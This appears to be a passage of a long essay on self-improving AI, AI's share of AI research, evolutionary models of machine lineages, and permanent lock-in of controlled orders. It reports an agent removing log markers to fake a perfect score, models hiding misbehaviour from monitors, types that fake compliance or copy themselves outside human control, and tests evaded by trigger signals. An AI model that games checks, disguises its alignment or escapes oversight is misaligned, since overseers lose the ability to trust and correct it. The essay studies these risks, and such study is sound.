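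Other systems go further in some ways. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which takes account of how well an agent's descendants perform, and Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while working on a problem. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, which predates the Darwin Gödel Machine, as able to edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. Machines therefore do more of the design work, but people still decide what the work is for as long as they choose the tests that define success.

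### How much AI research AI systems do

Building a new language model takes data, thousands of chips and a large staff, so only a company or a government can currently do it. But AI systems could eventually do most of the work within those organizations.

Anthropic announced in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that the figure is based on a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI, which runs from level 0, where AI does nothing, to level 5, where no person is involved. At level 3, AI does large pieces of work under close direction. At level 4, which is what "leads" means, AI does most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. More than 90 per cent of the work was at level 3 or above, but none of the areas measured had reached level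 5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* says that at level 5 an AI system would find a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy the solution by itself.

A rise from almost nothing to a quarter in six months is remarkable, but the figure covers only one company, and Anthropic calculated it from its own records, including messages between staff, using its own models to make the ratings. It also doesn't show who makes the important decisions. A researcher who spends ten minutes choosing an experiment may influence the result more than an AI system that spends ten hours running it.

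*Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (Ghaffary, Bloomberg) calls this the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. But the share of work AI does is different from the speed of progress. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety document Anthropic published with that model in September, reported no sustained doubling of the pace of progress.

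Both findings can be true. Suppose the 26 per cent is a share of working time, and Claude now does that work instantly while everything else takes as long as before. The whole job then takes 74 per cent of the time it used to, so progress is

1 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

times as fast. To double the pace, the work on which Claude only collaborates, about 64 per cent of the total, would also have to take over a third less time. Programmers call this kind of limit Amdahl's law: speeding up one step helps less and less as the other steps come to take up most of the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic has already run into it, because people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

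That bottleneck gives people some control, because they can keep unreviewed code out of use. It also gives the company a reason to let machines do the reviewing. About 30,000 AI agents were at work on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. An automated monitor checked their actions and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system flagged about 100,000 records of the agents' work a week for more checks, and about 50 of these, or one in 2,000, reached a person. People could hardly read every flagged record, but as a result machines already do most of the supervision of other machines.

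The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes three futures that Anthropic considers possible. Progress might stall, perhaps for lack of chips or energy. AI might do more and more of the work while people keep choosing its direction, so that a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000. Or AI systems might improve themselves without people. Anthropic thinks it is on the second path and considers a stall unlikely because it sees no sign of one. But the second path could lead to the third if people approve more AI work than they can understand.

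### How to tell when a system can evolve

An AI system could help to build its successor and still be unable to start a line of descendants outside the company. Rana and Singh want regulators to test whether a system could start such a line, asking "Can this system become a lineage?" instead of the usual question of how capable a model is. Their five questions about copying, inheritance, variation, selection and access apply to the model together with the tools and programs around it.

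The Darwin Gödel Machine makes a good test case, because its designers published how it works.

| Question | Darwin Gödel Machine | What people control |
|---|---|---|
| Can it start new copies? | Yes, one new agent in each round | The number of rounds, and the computers |
| Do changes persist? | Yes, in the code that each agent passes on | The archive, and the unchanging language model |
| Can it produce new variants? | Yes, agents write the changes themselves | Which parts of the system they can edit |
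| Does anything favour some variants? | Yes, scores on programming tests | The tests, and the rule for choosing parents |
| Does it have access to the outside world? | Very little | An isolated environment with limited network access and strict time limits |

Four of the five answers are yes, yet the system posed little danger. A regulator who only counted the answers would worry about the wrong things. Copying, inheritance, variation and selection make a system able to evolve, but its access to resources largely determines whether it can do so without permission. The same program would be much more worrying if it had a bank account and could rent computers, even if its test scores were no higher.

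Rana and Singh's proposed limits reflect this better than their list of questions does. The limits would forbid agents to rent computers or deploy themselves, and would require developers to keep agents in isolated environments and record any risky use of tools. Each version of an agent would carry a digital signature that its developer could revoke. Developers would also test in advance whether an agent still accepts being shut down in unfamiliar conditions. The Darwin Gödel Machine already met several of these requirements, including a full record of which agent descended from which, so the requirements need not prevent research.

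They would be harder to apply to an office assistant that remembers past work, writes its own tools and has access to the company's cloud account. That access makes the assistant useful. Rana and Singh don't say how much inheritance or variation would be too much, and someone would have to decide that before a regulator could enforce a limit.

### The year 2100 and other forecasts

Hoshor expected the takeover after 2100, later than most current forecasts of general AI. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), asked a panel of experts when AI would be better than the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it did, expected it around 2050. Together, these answers imply roughly a 40 per cent chance by 2050. Superforecasters,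 people with an unusually good record of prediction, gave a median date of 2047, also assuming it happened before 2100.

The AI Futures Project expects much faster progress. In its scenario *AI 2027* (2025), AI systems take over AI research in 2027, and in one of the two endings people lose control soon afterwards. The group presented this as a plausible story, and several members thought the events would probably come somewhat later.

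Forecasts in a survey by the research group AI Impacts depended heavily on how the question was framed. In late 2023 the group asked 2,778 AI researchers, whose combined answers gave a 50 per cent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. They gave the same chance that machines could fully take over every occupation by 2116. An occupation is mostly a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close, but they are 69 years apart, and Hoshor's 2100 falls between them. The researchers clearly didn't have one consistent timetable in mind. They also answered before most of the AI systems described here existed.

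None of these is a forecast of when machines will control their own evolution. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition leaves out physical work, so an AI system could meet it while people still ran the mines and chip plants. The system could also be better than any human researcher and still work on designs its owners chose and stop when they told it to. Forecasting a loss of control would also require predicting what companies and governments will allow, and AI experts have no special knowledge of that.

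Machines could also begin to evolve on their own before anyone builds general AI. The programs that evolved in Tierra were far simpler than a modern chatbot. A self-copying program would need to use little computing power, be hard to remove and be able to pass on useful changes. Progress towards human-level thinking might produce such a program sooner, but isn't necessary.

Hoshor expected altered humans to come first and biobots after them. That order looks less likely than his date, because computing has advanced much faster since 2011 than the engineering of living tissue. The best xenobots reproduced for four generations before stopping, and people supplied the cells. AI agents now do much of the work of building their successors.

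## Whether alignment lasts once people stop choosing which machines are copied

People still decide which versions of an AI system get computing power. Boudry and Friederich base their case for domestication on that decision, while Müller's group fears an ecosystem in which nobody makes it. Two papers model the disagreement mathematically. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models machines that design their own descendants while people ration computing power. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) also examines what happens to helpful machines after people stop rationing it.

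### A tree of possible programs

Biological mutations are small and random, and later mutations can undo them, but a machine that redesigns itself might produce a successor with almost nothing in common with it. Harris therefore pictures machine evolution as an endless tree in which each point is a program, each branch leads to a successor that the program might propose, and no branch leads back to an earlier program.

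He writes Q_nm for the probability that program m proposes program n as its successor. This follows mechanically from m's code, so people can't set it. He writes f_m for the fitness of program m, which here means the amount of computing power that people give to its descendants. If y_n(t) is the amount of program n in generation t, then

y_n(t + 1) = Σ_m Q_nm × f_m × y_m(t)

Σ_m means the sum over every possible parent m. A program becomes common if its parents are common, receive plenty of computing power and are likely to propose it.

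The statistician Ronald Fisher proved in 1930 that selection without mutation never lowers a population's average fitness. That guarantee fails on the tree of programs. If each program proposes only one successor, slightly worse than itself, fitness can fall towards zero. In this model, people can control copying only by refusing to run a bad successor, because they can't make the program propose a better one.

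### Which lineages prevail

A program's long-run success depends on what Harris calls its lineage exponent:

g_n = the limit of Z_n(s)^(1/s) as s grows without end

Z_n(s) is the total amount of program n's descendants after s generations, starting from one unit of n. The exponent g_n is therefore the average factor by which the lineage multiplies per generation over a very long time.

Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but designs descendants with a fitness of 1.5, while program B has a fitness of 1 but designs descendants with a fitness of 2. After one generation, A's lineage is three times as large as B's. By the fifth generation, B's lineage is slightly larger, and by the twentieth it is about 79 times as large as A's. A regulator who tested only the fitness of A and B would wrongly predict that A's lineage would end up larger.

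Harris proves that a trait takes over the population if the programs that have it keep a higher long-run growth factor than the programs that lack it. He also proves that no descendant can have a higher growth exponent than its ancestor, because the ancestor's exponent already includes the growth of its fastest-growing branch. Evolution then works by elimination. If every lineage has a definite exponent, any branch with a lower exponent than the original program eventually shrinks to a negligible share of the population.

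Average fitness is certain to reach its highest possible value if fitness also has a ceiling and every program has at least some fixed probability, η, of producing a "locked" copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and only ever copies itself. Like a saved game, it preserves what earlier programs achieved if a redesign goes badly. The archive in the Darwin Gödel Machine does a similar job, though its agents can go on producing altered offspring. Without a ceiling, poor programs may remain a large part of the population even when locked copies exist.

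High fitness is good for people only if fitter programs also tend to be more useful. If expected usefulness changes smoothly with fitness and has upper and lower limits, it settles at its value for the highest fitness, which could be low. If one bad program can do unlimited harm, even a tiny and shrinking share of bad programs could make the expected result catastrophic.

These theorems apply no matter who or what sets f. If people stopped choosing which machines are copied, whatever determined copying instead would set f.

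### Selecting for the appearance of alignment

Harris also considers people who go on choosing but judge badly. He divides a program's fitness into two parts:

f = f_C + f_D

Here f_C is the part of a program's fitness that comes from being capable, and f_D is the part that comes from deceiving the people who evaluate it. He assumes that the two traits evolve independently, that fitness has a ceiling, and that programs produce locked copies. Both parts then rise to their highest reachable values. People would have approved the computing power for every program in this population, but the programs would still become as good at deceiving them as any reachable program.

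This is a problem for the domestication argument, which assumes that breeders can see what they are breeding. But the theorem doesn't establish that deceptive programs do better than honest ones. If evaluators caught deceivers often enough to make honesty the better strategy, selection would favour honest programs by the same mathematics.

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) simulates a similar gap between a model's answers in alignment tests and its value in the real world. Each model has a collection of beliefs that affect both. The strength of selection is how much the test results count when developers decide which models to build on. A harmful belief that leads to good test answers could therefore spread.

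Harris suggests replacing human judgement with objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, because a machine gains nothing by charming an automatic test. He accepts that it could still cheat the test. In their companion paper on agents that direct their own improvement, Lo and Zhao describe a case from the Darwin Gödel Machine in which developers had added markers to an agent's logs to detect when it falsely claimed to have used a tool. One descendant got a perfect score by removing the markers. Automatic scoring may therefore remove the reward for misleading people without making machines honest.

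### Helpfulness as insurance

Machines' dependence on people favours helpful machines only if people treat them better than unhelpful ones. If helpful machines make humanity richer, unhelpful machines benefit too, without contributing. This is a problem for Samuel Butler's hope that machines would treat people kindly because they needed them, which is the starting point for Andrew Lo, a financial economist at MIT, and his colleague Chaoyi Zhao.

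In Lo and Zhao's model, an AI instance is a fixed amount of computing power, and a generation is one cycle of training and deployment. In each generation, an instance either serves people, which uses a fraction c of its resources, or puts all of them into copying itself. The proportion of a lineage's instances that serve people carries over from one generation to the next.

With probability p, a failure of shared software or hardware hits the whole lineage, and its instances need repair. People repair an instance that served them with probability s, and one that didn't with probability 1 − s. Machines can also repair themselves. The ratio h_A/h_H compares what self-repair saves with what human repair saves. If repairs are all that people offer, selection favours lineages in which the share of instances serving people is

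f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/(2s − 1)

Results below 0 count as 0, and results above 1 count as 1. The ratio p/c measures the value of helpfulness as insurance against failures. The next term subtracts the repairs that people waste on unhelpful machines, and the last term subtracts the machines' ability to manage without people.

Suppose failures happen in 2 per cent of generations and helping costs 10 per cent of resources. If people always repair the right machines and the machines can't repair themselves, selection favours machines that help 20 per cent of the time. That figure falls to about 15 per cent if people are right 95 per cent of the time, and to zero if they are right less than about 86 per cent of the time. Even if people are always right, selection stops favouring helping once self-repair is about a fifth as effective as human repair.

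*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) applies similar reasoning to agents that must choose between finishing a task and following a rule of conduct. If every copy in a lineage puts the task first, the lineage dies out the first time its environment rewards following the rule. A lineage can survive if some copies put the task first and others put the rule first.

Rewarding machines in ordinary times works better than repairing them after failures. In the same example, if people are right 95 per cent of the time, a reward worth about 11 per cent of an instance's normal earnings makes up for what it loses by helping, and selection favours helping all the time. But people must have something the machines can use, such as electricity or chips, and keep giving it to the right machines. Judging machines also takes effort, and Lo and Zhao warn that people may free-ride on those who do it.

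Machines may also remain partly aligned but not help people enough to sustain the human population. Lo and Zhao tested 400,000 combinations of assumptions in which people offered only repairs and machines couldn't repair themselves. Selection favoured enough helpfulness to sustain the population in 2.4 per cent of them. With a reward of 20 per cent of normal earnings, this rose to 36.4 per cent. Lo and Zhao chose the ranges of assumptions for illustration, so these percentages aren't probabilities that humanity will survive.

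### When human control makes alignment pay

While people still control deployment, they can also limit the copying of machines they judge to be self-directed. Lo and Zhao compare four heritable types under this control, leaving out failures and rewards. The self-directed type puts its own copying first, and the compliant type really serves people. The display type is self-directed but gives something up to look aligned, and the escape type gives something up to copy itself outside the channels people control.

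Let m be the number of copies an unpenalised self-directed machine makes in a generation. The penalty π is the fraction of copies that people deny to a machine they judge self-directed, and ε is the probability that they misjudge a machine. Display reduces a machine's copies by a fraction c_D, and escape reduces them by c_E. In the last three columns, m is 1 and the figures from Lo and Zhao are used, in which compliance reduces copies by 10 per cent, display by 15 per cent and escape by 20 per cent, and people misjudge 10 per cent of machines.

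| Type | Copies per generation | Penalty of 10% | Penalty of 30% | Penalty of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-directed | m[1 − (1 − ε)π] | **0.910** | 0.730 | 0.190 |
| Compliant | m(1 − c)(1 − επ) | 0.891 | **0.873** | 0.819 |
| Display | m(1 − c_D) | 0.850 | 0.850 | **0.850** |
| Escape | m(1 − c_E) | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |

Compliance is the most successful strategy only if the penalty is between about 12 and 56 per cent. Machines do better by openly directing themselves when the penalty is lower, and by faking compliance when it is higher, because people sometimes punish compliant machines by mistake, while a convincing fake always avoids punishment.

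Better judgement helps more than harsher punishment. With the same costs, compliance would win even under the maximum penalty if people misjudged fewer than about 5.6 per cent of machines. If they misjudged more than about 27 per cent, no penalty would make it win. If looking aligned costs less than being aligned, no penalty works, however accurately people judge the other machines. Similarly, more students will study if cheating takes longer than studying.

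There is some evidence that penalties can lead AI models to only appear well behaved. Lo and Zhao report that, in a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues, penalising misbehaviour visible in models' written reasoning could lead the models to hide it instead of stopping.

### When copying no longer depends on people

Lo and Zhao call the moment when human control over copying ends "decoupling". If selection under human control favored machines that only looked aligned, the population will have seemed aligned while being mostly self-directed. After decoupling, looking aligned no longer helps a machine get copied, so the appearance vanishes, even if no machine planned it.

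Genuine alignment lasts longer, but it also fades if people stop treating helpful machines better than others. When failures are rare, the number of fully aligned machines for each self-directed one falls roughly as

R_k = R_0 × (1 − c)^k

where R_0 is the ratio at decoupling and R_k is the ratio k generations later. If alignment costs 5 per cent and machines go through 50 generations in one human generation, the ratio falls to about 8 per cent of its starting value. With 120 machine generations, which means a new one every three months or so, it falls to about 0.2 per cent.

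People could prevent the loss of alignment by continuing to reward helpful machines, as long as people still had something to offer them. They would do best to start before decoupling, because aligned lineages that have become rare may take a long time to recover. Alignment can also survive if no less aligned type exists to replace it, because even when selection favours machines with no alignment, the population settles at the least aligned type present. If every lineage helps people at least 90 per cent of the time, helpfulness won't fall below 90 per cent until some change produces a less helpful lineage.

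The first few decades after decoupling could give a misleading picture of how helpful machines will be in the long run. In simulations where people kept favouring helpful machines for repairs, machines still helped at least 87 per cent of the time on average during the first human generation. The long-run rate was between 20 and 48 per cent, but typical runs took 12 to 45 human generations to get close to it.

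Real machines might change faster, because these simulations include only selection among fixed types. In an example from their companion paper, Lo and Zhao measured how long a population took to recover 99 per cent of the growth it lost when its environment changed. Recovery took about 145 generations with selection alone, 22 when individuals could pass on what they had learned, and about six when they also searched for improvements to themselves.

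Reliable AI could weaken human control well before decoupling. Lo and Zhao suppose that people keep the skills to manage without AI only to the extent that AI failures make those skills worth having. If each human generation has a 3 per cent chance of a major failure, and independence lowers people's reproductive success by 30 per cent, one person in ten stays independent. If a fully independent society could impose a 50 per cent penalty on machines that don't comply, this one could impose only 5 per cent. That is too little to deter them when complying puts them at a 10 per cent disadvantage.

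What happens to people afterwards depends on whether machines can repair themselves. If they can't, a shrinking human population makes fewer repairs, the machines decline too, and in the model they can't drive people to extinction. If they can, the outcome may depend on how fast each population grows. More people means more repairs, which favours helpful machines, but a fast-growing machine population can harm people before that happens. In 52 per cent of 1,000 simulated histories that started from the same conditions and differed only in the timing of failures, machines became helpful enough to sustain people within ten human generations.

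### How much detection would be enough

A simpler illustration, which comes from neither paper, gives a sense of the numbers. Suppose an aligned system leaves one copy per generation, while a self-directed one leaves 1.05. Inspectors find and remove a fraction d of the self-directed copies in each generation. Alignment wins if

1.05 × (1 − d) < 1

which means that d must be more than 1 − 1/1.05, or about 4.8 per cent. If inspectors catch 3 per cent, the self-directed type still grows about sixfold relative to the aligned type in 100 generations. If they catch 10 per cent, it shrinks to about a three-hundredth of its starting ratio. Inspectors can miss most of the self-directed systems and still win, provided they keep inspecting every generation.

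If inspectors also wrongly remove 2 per cent of aligned systems, the share of self-directed systems they must catch rises to about 6.7 per cent.

Disguise is a bigger problem. Suppose a variant gives up some of its advantage to look aligned, leaving 1.03 copies per generation, and inspectors catch only 2 per cent of them. Its growth factor is 1.03 × 0.98, or 1.0094, so it slowly outgrows the aligned systems. Inspectors who catch 10 per cent of the undisguised systems would see those disappear and might think the problem was solved. If the disguised variant started with one system for every 10,000 aligned ones, it would equal them in number after about 980 generations. That is about 245 years for systems with four generations a year, but less than three years for programs that copy themselves daily.

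### How far the models apply, and what would count against them

Real AI development doesn't fit either model well. Harris leaves out machines that communicate, and his tree doesn't allow lineages to merge, as real ones do. Merging could let a trait spread even if the lineage it came from died out. Lo and Zhao assume that instances of a lineage act independently. If they all acted alike, as copies of one model might, a lineage could no longer protect itself by having only some of them help. Selection would then nearly always favour complete helpfulness or none.

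The most important number may be c, which is what machines lose by serving people, before counting any rewards. Lo and Zhao assume it is always above zero. While customers pay for AI, the rewards can easily exceed this loss, as Boudry and Friederich would expect. Machines that no longer needed customers might still gain from being honest with one another, as Moravec hoped, but that wouldn't give them a reason to run hospitals for people.

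Researchers could test this in a closed environment by breeding agents to help even when it uses up their own resources, then removing the penalties and copying whichever agents gathered the most resources. The model predicts that helpful agents would become a smaller share of the population, at a rate set by how much helping uses up. The prediction would be wrong if they kept their share for many generations while helping still used up resources and self-directed variants were present. Pilgrim and colleagues' market, in which agents became less accurate when working carefully cost them money, is a small step towards such a test, but the researchers did the copying and only the agents' instructions changed.

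To test the claim about human judgement, researchers could start two populations from the same self-designing program, then have people score one and an automatic test score the other. Harris would expect selection to favour misleading human judges only in the population scored by people. If that population became no better at misleading people than the other, his case for objective scoring would be weaker.

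The most realistic test of whether alignment lasts would be to release self-copying systems on the open internet, which nobody should do. So the evidence will have to come from closed experiments, where machines have fewer ways to get copied and probably fewer ways to deceive people.

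## Whether a controlled order could last

Even if developers learn to build machines that stay helpful, and governments agree on an order that controls which machines may multiply, that order might not last. Bostrom argued that only a singleton could steer evolution permanently, but a singleton could do so only while it survived. An order that would very probably last a century might have almost no chance of lasting a million years.

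### The arithmetic of survival

If an order has the same chance, r, of failing in every year, its chance of surviving t years is

(1 − r)^t

| Yearly risk of failure | Chance of lasting 100 years | 1,000 years | 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 0.004% | practically none |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 37% | practically none |
| 1 in 1 million | 99.99% | 99.9% | 37% |
| 1 in 10 million | 99.999% | 99.99% | 90% |

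A government with a 0.1 per cent risk of falling each year would seem very secure to the people living under it, and it would have about a 90 per cent chance of lasting a century. To have the same chance of lasting a million years, it would need a yearly risk ten thousand times lower.

Governments have seldom come close to either figure. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years. Even a perfect government would face asteroids and supervolcanoes. Toby Ord put the risk that natural disasters will permanently destroy civilization at about 1 in 10,000 per century, or 1 in a million per year. That risk alone is ten times too high.

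### Why advanced AI might change the odds

In 2021 the writer Holden Karnofsky suggested that advanced AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years. He admitted in the Cold Takes post *Weak point in “most important century”* that his main treatment of the idea was "pretty hand-wavy". Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue for it in much more detail in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. They think that if most of the world's powers then set up an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, the institution could pursue almost any values for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. They claim that this is feasible, not that anyone will do it.

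The institution would first have to preserve its values. A written constitution does this badly, because its authors can't answer questions about cases they never imagined. An AGI could discuss thousands of difficult cases with the founders, and the institution could then store the whole AGI and consult it later.

Computers can keep such a file almost free of errors. Suppose each stored copy of a digit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong. If the computer keeps three copies and uses the majority value, the chance of error falls to about 3 in a million. With five copies it is about 1 in 100 million. This works only if the errors are independent, but a meteor that hit the building would destroy all the copies at once. The institution would therefore keep backups all over the Earth and later on other planets. With nuclear power or enough stored energy, its machines could also keep working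 if dust from an asteroid blocked the Sun for years, though people would still need food.

A controlled order would also need enforcers who don't grow old or change sides. Old age may matter less than expected, since Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would gain only about four years in power if nobody aged. Having loyal machines do all the essential work would make a bigger difference, because rebels usually need soldiers to join them or stand aside, and an army of loyal machines would do neither.

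In the extreme case, the institution could assign one AI system to watch each person. In 2022, renting chips with at least roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would cost about $700 trillion a year, seven times world output. But computing has become between 6 and 300 times cheaper per decade, and Finnveden and colleagues doubt that this much surveillance would be necessary. The institution would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or leaving for space without permission.

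### The parts that need obedient machines

Much of this plan assumes that somebody has already solved the problem it is meant to solve, because error correction preserves a treacherous AI system as accurately as a loyal one.

| Part of the plan | What it does | Does it need AI systems that already obey? |
|---|---|---|
| Error correction and backups | Keep stored values from changing by accident | No, but they preserve faults as well |
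| Interpretation | Applies old values to new cases | Yes |
| Resetting | Returns a system to an earlier state | Yes, because the earlier state must be sound |
| Supervision and voting among copies | Catch changes that affect only some systems | Yes, because copies can share a fault |
| Enforcement | Stops rebels and rivals | Yes |

Finnveden and colleagues think the argument is solid on storing values and defending a dominant institution, but they are less certain that AI systems could be made loyal and kept that way. They think the institution would face an easier version of the alignment problem than today's companies do, because its systems would need only human-level ability, and it could ban faster rivals and spend years examining each design.

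The institution gains these advantages only once it is dominant. If companies deploy disobedient AGI widely before then, it may be too late to use them. Testing could also fail, because a system could behave well until it saw a signal that its testers couldn't fake, such as the factors of a number too large for them to factorise. Human selection can also favour machines that only look aligned, as models by Harris and by Lo and Zhao show, and resetting such a machine would restore only its appearance of alignment.

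### From ten years of power to a million

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that actions taken now could have predictable effects in a million years, even apart from causing human extinction, which many people doubt. The title refers to effects that could easily have gone another way, last for much of civilization's future, and predictably make that future better or worse. History has been turbulent so far, but he suggests it could still settle, as a roulette ball moves unpredictably before coming to rest in a slot.

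He thinks several technologies could end the turbulence. Leaders who don't age could stay in power. People could fix their own beliefs permanently, so a zealot could make himself unable to doubt. Whoever designs new minds could give them approved opinions, and a dictator ruling such minds would hardly need secret police.

Nobody would need all of these at the start. Suppose a world government is fairly sure of holding power for 10 years, and uses them to secure the next 20, then the next 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If each period is twice as long as the last, 17 periods cover about 1.3 million years. A government with a 10 per cent chance of falling in each period has a 17 per cent chance of surviving them all. If the risk instead starts at 10 per cent and halves with each period, the government's chance of lasting for ever is about 81 per cent.

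The best reason to think the survival table may be too pessimistic is that it assumed a constant risk. But doubling the length of each period assumes a lot, because governments don't reliably become safer as they age. The Soviet Union collapsed even though it had had about seventy years to secure itself. MacAskill would reply that it lacked loyal machines, but then his argument depends on them too.

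He also expects society to become more stable once people have invented nearly everything they can, since new inventions would no longer threaten those in power. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, gives a reason why an end to invention could be bad. Rapid invention keeps changing which customs and institutions are most competitive, so few have time to displace the rest. If invention stopped, the most competitive ones could spread everywhere and stay. An end to invention would therefore help a controlled order last if one already existed, but would otherwise strengthen competitive selection.

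### Values that change through learning

Even a perfectly copied AI guardian could change by learning, and it would have to keep learning because the world it guarded would keep changing. Suppose its founders told it to protect human beings, and uploads appeared a century later. The founders' instructions wouldn't settle whether uploads are human, so the guardian would have to decide. If it counted them as human, a few people could outvote everyone else by copying themselves a billion times. If it didn't, the uploads' owners could delete them at will.

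Finnveden and colleagues suggest starting up several untouched copies of the original guardian, giving each the evidence in a different order, and comparing their answers. MacAskill likens this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. But Madison would have to learn what a computer was before he could rule on one, and his opinions might change as he learned. The same could happen to the copies. If they kept disagreeing, a very cautious institution could avoid the subject, or even halt philosophy and technology. It would then never discover its own moral mistakes. And if it halted technology too soon, it couldn't leave Earth before the Sun made the planet uninhabitable.

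*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes a harsher way to keep officials from developing new opinions. A government could staff its police and civil service with copies of one trusted upload, then delete each copy after a short period of work and replace it with a fresh one. Some uploads might agree to this if they regarded deletion as no worse than forgetting an evening, but deleting those that objected would be mass killing.

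### Rivals inside the order

Shulman's uploads could also be harder to deter from war. He imagines two powers, one made up of ordinary individuals and the other of copies who don't mind being deleted. Either could destroy the other by striking first, but retaliation would kill 90 per cent of the attacker's population. Ordinary people would find that terrible, but the copies could treat it as a temporary shortage of hardware. An order that relied on the fear of death to keep the peace would need some other way to restrain the copies.

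Finnveden and colleagues are most unsure about computer security when they ask how much control an institution would need. If one guardian ran everything, a hacker who found a flaw in it might corrupt every copy, including the backups. If the founders instead used several guardians of different designs, a single flaw would be less likely to affect them all, but the guardians might disagree and become rivals.

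### Selection among the stars

Expansion into space would test the order most severely, because messages between stars take years and the centre could not quickly stop a rebellion.

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, modelled what happens if nobody is in charge. His colonists send out "seeds", which land at a star, build up resources and launch more seeds. He assumes that colonists differ in what they want, that each colony makes its own choices, and that whoever reaches an empty star first gets it. If a colony launches N seeds, and it takes A launches for one seed to survive the journey, then ignoring competition for the same stars its expected number of successors is

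G = N / A

Suppose A is 100 and a colony waits until it can launch 1,000 seeds, which gives it 10 successors. A rival that leaves sooner with 200 seeds gets only two successors, but it is now ahead. A third that leaves even sooner with 100 seeds gets only one, but it is further ahead. Hanson concludes that G settles at 1 at the front of the expansion. The leading colonists give up all growth in numbers for speed, and any who stop to build something else, such as a concert hall, fall behind.

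Carl Shulman objected on his blog, Reflective Disequilibrium (2012), that colonists who care about happy lives could expand just as fast and create those lives afterwards. Their probes would need only a few extra instructions, which might slow them by one part in a trillion. Over 10 billion light years, they would fall behind by a hundredth of a light year, far less than the differences chance would produce. Because the universe is expanding, only a limited number of galaxies are within reach, so the faster type would have limited time to exploit its lead. A commenter replied that the plan required a lot of foresight and self-control, and Shulman answered that engineers could build self-control into a probe.

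The number of hops also matters. *Space races* points out that Hanson's colonists make many short hops, whereas long-range colonists would go through few generations. If one type gained 1 per cent on another at each hop, it would lead by only 5 per cent after five hops, but by about 21,000 to one after 1,000.

Bostrom suggests that a singleton could keep its colonists loyal by giving each of them a fundamental desire to obey the singleton's basic laws. One law would require their descendants to share that desire. The colonists would check new probes more strictly as technology improved, so that the chance of defection approached zero.

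Each probe's chance of becoming disloyal would have to approach zero faster than the number of probes grew. If a singleton sent 100 billion probes across the galaxy, and each had a one-in-a-billion chance of becoming disloyal, about 100 would defect. The harm they did would depend on whether star systems were easier to defend or to conquer. If defence was much easier, as MacAskill thinks it might be, the rebels couldn't take their loyal neighbours' territory. But the singleton couldn't retake the rebels' territory either, and a rebel at the edge of settled space could keep expanding. Bostrom's proposal therefore works best when the singleton sends loyal colonists everywhere before anyone else sets out.

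The question could become urgent sooner than it may seem. MacAskill cites an estimate that minutes or hours of the Sun's energy output could send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to all the galaxies within reach. If many independent groups launched their own spacecraft, a common order might never be possible again. Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, likewise says that our descendants' behaviour will depend on how strongly they coordinate "during a crucial era".

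Others disagree about whether a colonised universe would be safe. An article in Nautilus argues, from evolutionary biology and international relations, that colonising space could make human annihilation more likely. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to the same argument, calls its picture of conflict "largely flawed and unpersuasive" and warns that taking it too seriously could delay or prevent a good future in space. A strong common order would address some of the worry about conflict, but it would also concentrate power.

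### The same tools in a tyrant's hands

Any method that could protect a good order could also protect a bad one. Shulman says that his identical officials could enforce a liberal democratic constitution or "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". In either case, there could be one official for each of the other residents.

As Bostrom warned, a bad singleton would have no better-run neighbours to overtake it, invade it or supply it with better technology. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their own system because they saw richer and happier societies abroad. The people of a worldwide tyranny would have no such example, and they couldn't wait for the dictator to die if he could upload himself. MacAskill imagines Stalin doing this in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.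 MacAskill also says that the people most likely to become world dictators are unusually likely to be sadists or psychopaths.

Even a well-intentioned lock-in could end most people's influence. Suppose twelve well-meaning officials write a permanent constitution for the world and build machines to enforce it. Human influence on the future would then be enormous, but nearly all of it would belong to those twelve people. Everyone else would be no more able to reverse the officials' decisions than if machines had made them.

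A worldwide referendum would be fairer, but only to people alive at the time. If the population stayed at eight billion and people lived for 80 years, about 100 trillion people would live under the constitution over a million years, and only one in 12,500 of them would have been alive to vote on it.

MacAskill points out that refusing to lock in one's values can also seem reckless, since a fascist might take over later and lock in his own. But the fascist can reason the same way about democrats. If each side expects the other to make its rule permanent, both have a reason to act first, even if they would prefer to leave the future open.

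### Orders that people could still change

Finnveden and colleagues suggest a compromise, an institution that resists every source of change except a few that people have endorsed, such as voting or moral reflection. Germany's constitution is similar. Parliament can amend most of it but cannot abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity. On a larger scale, machines could stop anyone from seizing power while leaving voters free to change almost everything else.

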